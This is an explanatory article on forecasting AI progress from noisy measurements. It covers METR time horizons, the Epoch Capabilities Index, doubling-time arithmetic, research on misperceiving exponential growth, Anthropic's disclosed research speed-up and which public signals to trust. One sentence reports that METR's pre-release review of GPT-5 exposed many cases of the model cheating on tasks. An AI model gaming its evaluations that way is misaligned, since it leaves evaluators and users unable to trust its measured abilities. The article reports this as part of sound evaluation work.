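# Forecasting the pace of AI progress from noisy signals: how a non-specialist can tell a short burst from a lasting trend

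## What is being forecast, and how progress is measured

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how capable artificial intelligence systems will be at a future date, or when they will reach a given level of ability. Research groups, AI companies, government bodies and private forecasters all attempt it. Most start by comparing AI models' scores on standard tests with the models' release dates. These are mainly large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can now write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best-known series of measurements begins only in 2019, so the record is short.

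### Level, speed and change of speed

People arguing about AI progress often confuse three questions: how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving, and whether that speed is changing. These are like a car's position, speed and acceleration, and someone can know one of them well and another hardly at all.

All three questions got new answers in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models could now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week (the level), as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the length of the tasks within reach was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (the speed).

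Two weeks earlier, METR had looked for a change of speed at a single company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's scores on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A factor of 1.1 would mean almost no change, while 2.9 would mean that one year now brings almost three years of progress at the earlier rate.

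An error in one of these answers need not spoil the others. METR's usual method treats the average time that people need for each task as exactly known, which it isn't. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those human times through the whole calculation. The estimated ability of the models could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The reason is simple enough: an error that stretches all the tasks by the same factor lifts the whole trend line without tilting it. (One bias that ErnestScribbler could not test might tilt it. If METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, the doubling time would be off too.)

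So a person can be quite unsure how good the models are but fairly sure how fast they are getting better. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip therefore advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest point on it. This is good advice for judging the speed of progress, but it helps less with judging whether that speed has changed, because researchers then have to compare two slopes, each estimated from a small number of models.

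### The measuring instruments

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, for example a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Since the tasks stay the same, scores from 2024 and 2026 are comparable. But a ten-point rise from 40% to 50% doesn't necessarily take the same amount of improvement as one from 85% to 95%. The essay *General capability* points out that a small gain in score may come with a huge gain in ability, or the other way round.

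The frontier is the best performance that any model has reached by a given date. Forecasters usually track it rather than the average, because companies keep releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, includes a model in its main frontier series only if it scored higher than every earlier release. A frontier defined this way can never fall. A disappointing model shows up only as a longer gap before the next point, and a lucky score stands as the record until a later model beats it.

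Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark can distinguish between models only when their scores fall between its floor and its ceiling. Early on, bad and terrible models all score at the floor, which is 0% on many tests and 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. Later, good and superb models all score near 100%. A benchmark is saturated when models solve nearly all its tasks, which Epoch AI finds tends to happen within one to three years. No single benchmark therefore lasts long enough to show whether progress in 2026 is faster than it was in 2023.

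A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. The main public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how quickly scores climb as models improve. The expected score is then

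expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. When the same models take both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how far apart the two tests are in difficulty, and enough such overlaps put all the tests on one scale. Epoch AI set that scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, is at 150. Only differences between values are meaningful. In theory, ten points represent the same gain anywhere on the scale, but the spacing depends on the statistical model, much as it does with IQ. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models, and the 1.9-fold estimate refers to the AECI.

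METR's measure has a unit that is easier to picture. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily take over two hours of somebody's job, because the tasks are self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. Success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had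 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The debate often refers to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. This training relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example, and Epoch AI links the arrival of reasoning models to a speed-up in AI progress that year.

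### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Time horizons grow by multiplication. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. On an ordinary chart, the early models sit close to the bottom and the latest ones rise steeply, but the chart would look much the same if the growth rate had never changed. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling has the same height, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from ten hours to twenty. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, faster doubling as a steeper line, and a change in the growth rate as a bend.

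The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. With a doubling time of d months, a quantity doubles 12/d times in a year, so

growth per year = 2^(12/d)

A doubling time of 7 months means 12/7 = 1.71 doublings a year, so the yearly growth factor is 2^1.71 = 3.3. The table shows the same calculation for doubling times of 4.3 and 3.6 months. METR measured the 7-month doubling time over the whole period since 2019 and the 4.3-month one on models since 2023. The 3.6-month figure is from November 2026.

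| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.71 | 3.3 times | 11 hours |
| 4.3 months | 2.79 | 6.9 times | 48 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.33 | 10 times | 102 hours |

The difference between 4.3 and 3.6 months looks like a quibble, about three weeks. After two years it has become a factor of two.

Doubling times depend on the choice of tasks as well as on the models. When METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Both estimates used mostly the same models, so much of the apparent speedup came from the change in tasks.

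The logarithmic scale can also distort the pace of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be nearly equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Even if the best systems improved at a steady pace, their horizons would grow quickly up to about 30 minutes, and then progress would seem to slow down.

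### One series, three readings

Suppose an invented capability index adds one score each quarter, for the newest leading model, and any score can be up to three points above or below the model's true ability. These errors are noise, meaning variation in a measurement that does not reflect a change in the thing measured. The first five scores are 100, 101, 105, 106 and 108, close to a steady gain of two points a quarter. The next two are 113 and 115, whereas the earlier trend would have given 110 and 112.

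Two scores in a row may have come out high by chance. A new training method may have produced a level shift, a one-time jump (here of four points) after which growth continues at the old rate. Or there may have been a slope change, a lasting change in the growth rate, here from two points a quarter to four.

| Quarter | Score | Expected if noise | Expected if level shift | Expected if slope change |
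|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 6 | 113 | 110 | 114 | 112 |
| 7 | 115 | 112 | 116 | 116 |
| 8 | 119 | 114 | 118 | 120 |
| 9 | 122 | 116 | 120 | 124 |
| 10 | 128 | 118 | 122 | 128 |

Through quarter 7, every expected value is within three points of the score. Noise is by then the weakest explanation, since it requires two scores at the very edge of its range, but it can't be ruled out until quarter 8. A level shift can't be ruled out until quarter 10, a full year after the first odd score. Even then, someone could argue that there had been a second jump. Refuting that takes some knowledge of what produced the gains, because the scores alone are consistent with it.

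People want a forecast in quarter 7, when nobody can yet tell the explanations apart. By quarter 15, two years later, the score would be 128 if the old trend continued, 132 with the level shift and 148 with the slope change. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the same were true of the invented points, models' time horizons in quarter 15 would be 1.7 times longer with the level shift than on the old trend, and 16 times longer with the slope change.

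In real data, noise isn't limited to three points. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to more than two years of progress at the seven-month doubling time. Level shifts and slope changes can also happen together, as Epoch AI found when it compared reasoning models with other models. A fast stretch can also end. *METR Time Horizons* considers what would happen if horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven. Over a long enough period, the burst would look like a large level shift, because models would end up with horizons about ten times longer than without it and then improve at the old speed.

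### What depends on the answer

Over a student's three-year course, time horizons will grow about 35-fold if they double every 7 months, or about 1,000-fold if they double every 3.6 months. Neither figure is enough to predict which jobs will exist. But the student has to choose a career now, and a choice that looks safe under the slower rate may not be safe under the faster one.

Companies are already acting on the trend. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, although METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. A firm that mistakes two lucky scores for a change in the trend's slope may cut staff it still needs. If it dismisses a real change, it may sign a five-year contract for work that software will soon do very cheaply.

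Legislators work with longer delays. If a law takes eighteen months to pass and come into force, models will by then have horizons about 6 times or 32 times as long as when it was drafted, depending on which of the two doubling times holds.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which Cotra (2026) discusses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR's overall judgement for October 2026 was a speed-up of about 2 times on well-specified tasks, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already met the threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" it.

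## What outsiders cannot see, and how they misjudge what they can

Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic has met its own threshold. The obvious method would be to compare each model's abilities with the computing power used to build it and the date it was finished, but AI companies publish these facts for only some of their models. People also tend to misread the published figures, because growth and changes in growth are hard to judge by intuition.

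### Few models have both numbers

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the forecast. Costa audited the data instead. For each of 62 AI systems, Costa checked whether, as of 12 August 2026, anyone had estimated its training compute (the amount of calculation used to make it) and whether METR had measured its time horizon. Twenty-seven of the systems were closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model private and sells access. The other 35 were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

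| | Systems | Compute estimate | METR time horizon | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Few systems have both a compute figure and a METR horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems in the sample have no compute figure, including all those from 2026. None of the open-weight systems has a METR horizon, so a sudden improvement among them would not show up in the main series.

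This makes it hard to find out why AI is improving. If the gains come mainly from spending more on chips, a forecaster can study chip supply and company budgets, and expect progress to slow when the money runs short. If they come from better training methods, budgets are a poorer guide. To separate the two, a researcher needs figures for compute and ability for the same models. Costa could draw a line through the seven systems that have both, but couldn't tell from so few systems, so close together in time, whether compute, algorithms, data or the testing method produced the gains. The researcher also can't treat the missing figures as missing at random, since companies choose what to disclose.

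Outsiders guess at what they cannot see. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, cost about five times as much to use. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd took this as some evidence that the model was about five times larger. That inference is reasonable, but a company may also charge more because customers will pay it.

The measurements of ability have a different weakness because most of them come from one source. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. If METR's tasks have a flaw, all 52 results share it, so Costa warns against counting them as independent confirmations.

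Costa also estimated how much METR's switch to a larger task set had stretched the scale. For seven systems that METR measured on both sets, one doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimated that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems measured on both sets.

For the audit, Costa chose systems that suited the original forecast or had historical importance, and lists four known omissions, so a different sample would give different percentages. The companies' private records may also be much more complete than the public ones.

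Even when METR does measure a model, the result can be vague. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cotra explained some of the reasons in March 2026. METR had few very long tasks, the times humans would need for those were often guesses, and the best models were close to the maximum score on the whole set.

### Models that the public has never used

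Charts of AI progress usually place each model at its public release date. By then the company's staff may have been using it for some time, and some models are never released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) identifies one model only as "Model 2". For its study of Anthropic, METR obtained the dates on which models became available to most employees. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) counts these dates among the most useful facts in the study because they put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

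Adding internal models can change the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build better successors), concedes that the public models alone fit a level shift, in which Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old pace. The newer internal models don't fit this pattern, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

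So although the question took until quarter 10 to answer in the invented series, people inside the company may be able to answer it sooner. Outsiders learned of these scores only because Anthropic let METR see them. METR worked from records and interviews, and never tried the unreleased models.

### What Anthropic told the public in August 2026

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

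The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

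The public sentence was not false, but somebody who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, while people inside the company were looking at 1.97 and wondering whether the true figure was above 2. The difference mattered because two is the number in Anthropic's safety policy. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

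The same problem then affected METR's own evidence when Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had to write about the findings without seeing the unredacted report. Members of the UK Parliament have not seen it either. Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee that covers science and business, asked Anthropic for a confidential copy by 11 December in a letter of 4 December 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, after the company had declined an earlier request.

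Full access would help, though perhaps less than outsiders might hope. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts but still treats a slowdown, a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030.

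### Growth looks slower than it is

Most people greatly underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people for intuitive answers to questions such as what a pollution index will be in five years if it has stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. They did badly with graphs as well as with numbers, and worse when growth was faster. Explaining exponential growth to them did not help, and people who dealt with growth in their daily lives did no better.

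Having more data did not stop people from underestimating exponential growth either, as Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation of Exponential Time Series Is Not Enhanced by Having More Data Points*. Later researchers found ways to reduce the error, mostly in studies of the COVID-19 epidemic. In *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) reported three studies run in the United States in March 2020. People perceived the spread of the virus as roughly linear, but gave higher estimates after the researchers told them to avoid this mistake. Schonger and Sele, in *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*, found that people underestimated growth less when they read about doubling times than when they read about percentage growth rates.

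Logarithmic charts, which AI researchers often use, may make trends harder for a lay reader to judge. In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. About 84% of those who saw the linear chart answered a basic question about it correctly, compared with about 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one.

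Straight-line forecasts of AI time horizons can be far too low. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes in August 2025, a gain of about 4.6 minutes a month. Extending that gain in a straight line gives 3.4 hours by November 2026. Doubling every seven months gives about 10 hours, and the more recent doubling time of 4.3 months gives about 26. METR's estimate that November was about a working week, though the tasks changed along the way, so the comparison is rough. The straight-line forecast was too low by a factor of more than ten, while the one based on the recent doubling time was off by less than a factor of two.

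People also flatten trends that aren't exponential. When they continue a rising line by eye, they usually draw it too low, which psychologists call damping. In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) found that people drew shallow or fading trends too steep. People wouldn't make that error if they were simply starting from the last point and not moving far enough from it. The results fit better with the idea that people expect the sort of growth they usually meet in life, most of which fades. Damping appeared even among people who made only one forecast, so they could not have picked it up from other charts in the experiment.

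Expecting a trend to flatten is a fairly sensible habit. A child who grows six centimetres a year eventually stops growing, and AI progress will presumably slow down at some point too. People who forecast a slowdown too early will then seem right, but on METR's series they would have been wrong from 2019 until at least late 2026.

### Noticing that a trend has changed

Noticing that a trend has changed takes a different skill. Massey and Wu (2005) tested this skill with coloured balls in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. Draws began from a mostly red bin and could at some point switch permanently to a mostly blue one. After each draw, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw. They also knew the share of balls in each bin's majority colour, which was sometimes 60%, making colour a weak signal, and sometimes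 90%, making it a strong one.

The correct answer follows from Bayes' rule. If q is the chance of a switch before each draw, and a blue ball is d times as likely after the switch as before it, then after one blue ball on the first draw

odds that the switch has happened = q / (1 − q) × d

With 60% majorities d is 1.5, and with 90% majorities it is 9. The same blue ball then means very different things:

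| Chance of a switch per draw | Unreliable colours (60/40) | Reliable colours (90/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 16% |
| 20% | 27% | 69% |

Participants' answers varied much less than they should have. People focused on the ball and paid too little attention to the system that produced it, which Massey and Wu call system neglect. They overreacted when switches were rare and colours unreliable, and underreacted when switches were common and colours reliable. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) found the same pattern in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, where people predicted the next value of a fluctuating sales series, a task closer to reading a chart of AI progress.

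None of these experiments involved AI, so we can only infer that people who follow AI make the same errors. The inference is fairly safe for exponential growth, because a time horizon that doubles every few months is the kind of series that people underestimated. It is less safe for regime shifts, because the participants knew how often switches happened and how reliable a signal each ball was, and an AI observer knows neither.

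Suppose the pace of AI progress changes about once every four years, and half of the changes are slowdowns. The chance that a slowdown begins in any given quarter is then about 3%. Suppose also that a disappointing flagship model is twice as likely during a slowdown as at other times. One disappointment should then raise the probability of a slowdown to about 6%, and three in a row, one per quarter, should raise it to about a third. These assumptions are guesses, but they would have to be far off for a single bad launch to be strong evidence.

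### The "wall" of 2024 and the launch of GPT-5

In November 2024 many people concluded that AI progress was running out. *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, 2024), published in The Information, had reported that OpenAI's next large model was a much smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a competitor, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, had levelled off. Popular retellings turned these reports into the claim that scaling had "hit a wall".

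The reporters seem to have been largely right about the model. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which was expensive and only modestly better. But companies had already found another way to improve their models. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and METR later gave it a horizon of about 20 minutes. Its successor o3, from April 2025, reached about an hour and a half, which is two doublings in seven months, during the period when progress had supposedly stalled. Epoch AI's data also show a speed-up in 2024.

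GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 to another round of disappointment. Some of the trouble had little to do with ability: a fault on the first day sent many questions to a weaker model, and users missed the older one that OpenAI had removed. But the conclusions were sometimes sweeping. Newport (2025) asked in The New Yorker, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

METR's measurement of GPT-5 looked ordinary. If o3's horizon of an hour and a half had grown at the old seven-month doubling time, the best model in August would have reached about 2 hours 10 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The faster trend since 2023 would have put it at about 2 hours 45 minutes, so people who had hoped for that pace had some reason to be disappointed. The uncertainty in the measurement was easily wide enough to cover both trends.

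GPT-5's horizon was about 40 times as long as GPT-4's, but only about one and a half times as long as o3's. Most people probably did not compare it with a model from 2023. Companies now release models every few months, so each one improves only a little on the last, and a steady trend can feel like stagnation to someone who expects a large improvement with every new version number.

Overreaction to a noisy signal fits these episodes better than damping does, because people took a report about one model, or one bad launch, as a sign that growth was ending. Damping, the tendency to expect too little growth, may have contributed, since people who expect growth to fade will readily believe that it has. But these two episodes were chosen with hindsight, and the same reactions would now look far-sighted if progress had stopped in 2025.

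People can overreact to good news too. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, compares AI's run of successes to a tennis player winning all the major tournaments, which would lead nobody to expect the player to win the Tour de France. On this view, passing the bar exam and summarising documents were examples of the same achievement, because a person could do each part in a few minutes without much context. The warning was sound, and it applies equally to claims that AI had hit a wall, which mistook a problem with pre-training for a problem with AI in general. But the essay also used it to support a forecast that human-level AI was decades away, and expressed doubt that models would soon take on long work with many revisions. Models have since moved well beyond tasks that take a person a few minutes.

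### What specialists know, and what they have reason to say

Anyone could have tried the o1 preview in November 2024, but a specialist was more likely to see that it mattered because it offered a way forward that did not depend on pre-training alone. In July 2025, weeks before GPT-5, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved enough problems for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that the company would not release anything with that level of ability for months. People who knew this had less reason to treat GPT-5 as the limit of what OpenAI could do.

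Evaluators may see evidence that someone who tries a chatbot for an afternoon does not. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), its staff tested GPT-5 before release and used AI to review the model's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions that made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

Yet specialists have also been too slow to expect change. METR's finding of a substantial speed-up at Anthropic surprised many people, including the team at METR, and Mowshowitz was surprised that it did. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of December, after raising the number a little in case the trend had become faster. Within two months Claude Opus 4.6 was at about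 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. These people understand exponential growth, so their mistake looks more like underreaction to a change, although the signals they had were noisy and some caution was reasonable.

Insiders know the most but also have the most reason to shade what they say. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the 2024 reports of a slowdown by posting "there is no wall". The post was a good guide to the trend, but he would have had reason to write it whether or not it was true. When GPT-5 launched, he likened it to a PhD-level expert in any subject, which must have made the disappointment worse. Sutskever had an incentive too, because his new company was betting on a different approach from the one that had supposedly levelled off.

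Anthropic has a reason to underestimate its speed-up, because a high estimate would put it over its own safety threshold, and a reason to overestimate it, because a low one might make it look less impressive to investors. METR's reviewers did not think that the February edition of the company's risk report adequately supported its claim of very low risk (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). But the company also publishes unflattering information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the August edition with a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose, provided that it was not leaving out the worst.

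Sincere insiders can also be wrong about their own speed. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures lines of code, not their quality. People's impressions can be even less accurate. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 246 real tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The 16 programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown tells us little about 2026, but the gap between the programmers' estimated and measured speed is a good reason to be careful with staff surveys.

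A company can face lawsuits over what it tells investors. This may make its legal documents seem more trustworthy, but it also gives the company a reason to mention every risk that might matter, however unlikely. When Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, it may have been giving its best estimate, or protecting itself in case the estimate turned out too low.

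## Choosing which signals to follow

People who can't see inside AI companies, and have reason to discount what their staff say, can still look at plenty of public evidence, but that evidence often conflicts. In autumn 2026, AI test results rose fast while AI shares fell, and most businesses still saw no effect of AI on their profits.

The table compares eight signals. The delay is roughly how long it takes for a change in AI capabilities to show up in the signal.

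| Signal | What it measures | Delay | What else moves it | Who gains from a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark | Success on one fixed set of tasks | Days | Targeted training, the test set-up | The developer with the top score |
| Capability index | Overall standing across many benchmarks | Weeks | The mix of benchmarks, the statistical model | Developers, above all those that run their own index |
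| Time horizon | Length of self-contained task within a model's reach | Weeks or months | Choice of tasks, errors in the human times | Developers and their investors |
| Company revenue | What customers pay | Months | Prices, sales effort, supply of chips | The company and its shareholders |
| Business survey | What managers report about AI at their firm | A year or more | Wording of the question, slow habits | Sellers of AI and of advice about it |
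| Share prices | Changes in the profits investors expect | None | Interest rates, financing, politics | Shareholders |
| Personal experience | How one product handles one person's tasks | None with the newest model, a year or more with an old one | Product design, the user's skill | Hardly anyone |
| News of breakthroughs | The best result so far in some field | Days to months | Money spent on the attempt, silence about failures | Developers and news outlets |

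### Test scores

Test scores arrive quickly, but companies can influence them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from 1.5 to 3.5 hours on METR's chart, and that anyone could read descriptions of the candidate tasks. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering. A company could write or buy similar practice material to lengthen its model's horizon without making the model much better at anything else. This doesn't prove that any company did so, and METR has since enlarged its task set. But companies do have a motive. The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic compete on the chart and that Wall Street studies it.

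Scores from one independent tester are easier to compare than the best score each company reports for itself, because the test set-up also affects results. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran every model with the same simple software for operating a computer, since using developers' own versions would have made the comparison unfair. It also documented its hardware, which can affect coding scores.

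Some companies gain when AI models score low. Snorkel AI, for example, sells data for training them. Its page *Knowledge Work* reports that the best model passed 45.9% of the 122 tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. The same model's score was 77.4%, presumably because it got credit for partly finished work. How good the model looks depends on how useful a partly finished task is.

A capability index reduces these problems, since a company would have to train for dozens of tests at once to move it much.

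### Money

Revenue is harder to inflate, because somebody has to pay. But customers can buy a lot more AI without getting a lot more done. OpenAI's own researchers are a good example. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher used AI agents worth more than $600 a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). By October the figure was $2,400, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. Yet Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, noticed that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If these researchers had been paying customers, revenue from them would have quadrupled in two months with hardly any more experiments to show for it. (A shortage of chips may have held the experiments back, and the experiments may have become better.)

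Revenue is also easy to extrapolate carelessly. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to a forecast that Anthropic will take in $2 trillion in 2030, comparing it to expecting a growing baby to reach a trillion pounds.

Chipmakers' revenue depends largely on what AI companies hope to sell later. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, mostly from data centres. The builders of those data centres may be right about future demand, but their orders are based on forecasts and partly reflect optimism, so a forecaster can't treat them as independent evidence.

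### Experience and news

Personal experience of AI tends to change in jumps. In the essay *November Inflection* (2026), a programmer with almost four decades of experience describes writing a last line of code by hand in late 2025, around when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The essay quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the models had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line". METR's trend showed nothing unusual at that point. Checking a tool's work may take more time than the tool saves if it fails one time in three, but the tool may be worth using all day once it fails only one time in ten.

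People can judge well from experience whether AI is useful for their own work, but not how fast it is improving, because their experience can stay the same for a year and then change in a week.

News of breakthroughs tends to overstate what AI can do, whereas a bad afternoon with a chatbot tends to understate it. Companies announce the problems a model solved and seldom mention the ones it didn't. They may also have used a model or a budget that ordinary users don't have, as OpenAI did at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

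### Why the signals disagreed in autumn 2026

Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Investors could have all of these worries and still believe that AI would keep improving.

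Share prices can fall even when profits are growing fast, if investors expected faster growth. If investors lower their forecast for a company's profits from tripling to doubling, the fair price drops by about a third. Competition can also lower share prices. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 tied with Kimi 3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When rivals are this close, customers get better AI at lower prices and shareholders may get very little.

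The profit figures come from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), in which the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. McKinsey published it in August, so the answers can't reflect the models released that autumn. The question also misses growth, because a firm whose gain rises from 1% of profit to 10% is counted the same way in both years. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and better models can't raise the profits of firms that don't use them.

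The test results measured what the newest models could do, the survey measured what firms had got out of older ones, and share prices depended on who would make money in future, so all three could be right. But if test results kept rising like this for another three years and the survey still stood at 37%, that would suggest the tests had measured something firms don't much need.

### Whether benchmark trends describe real work

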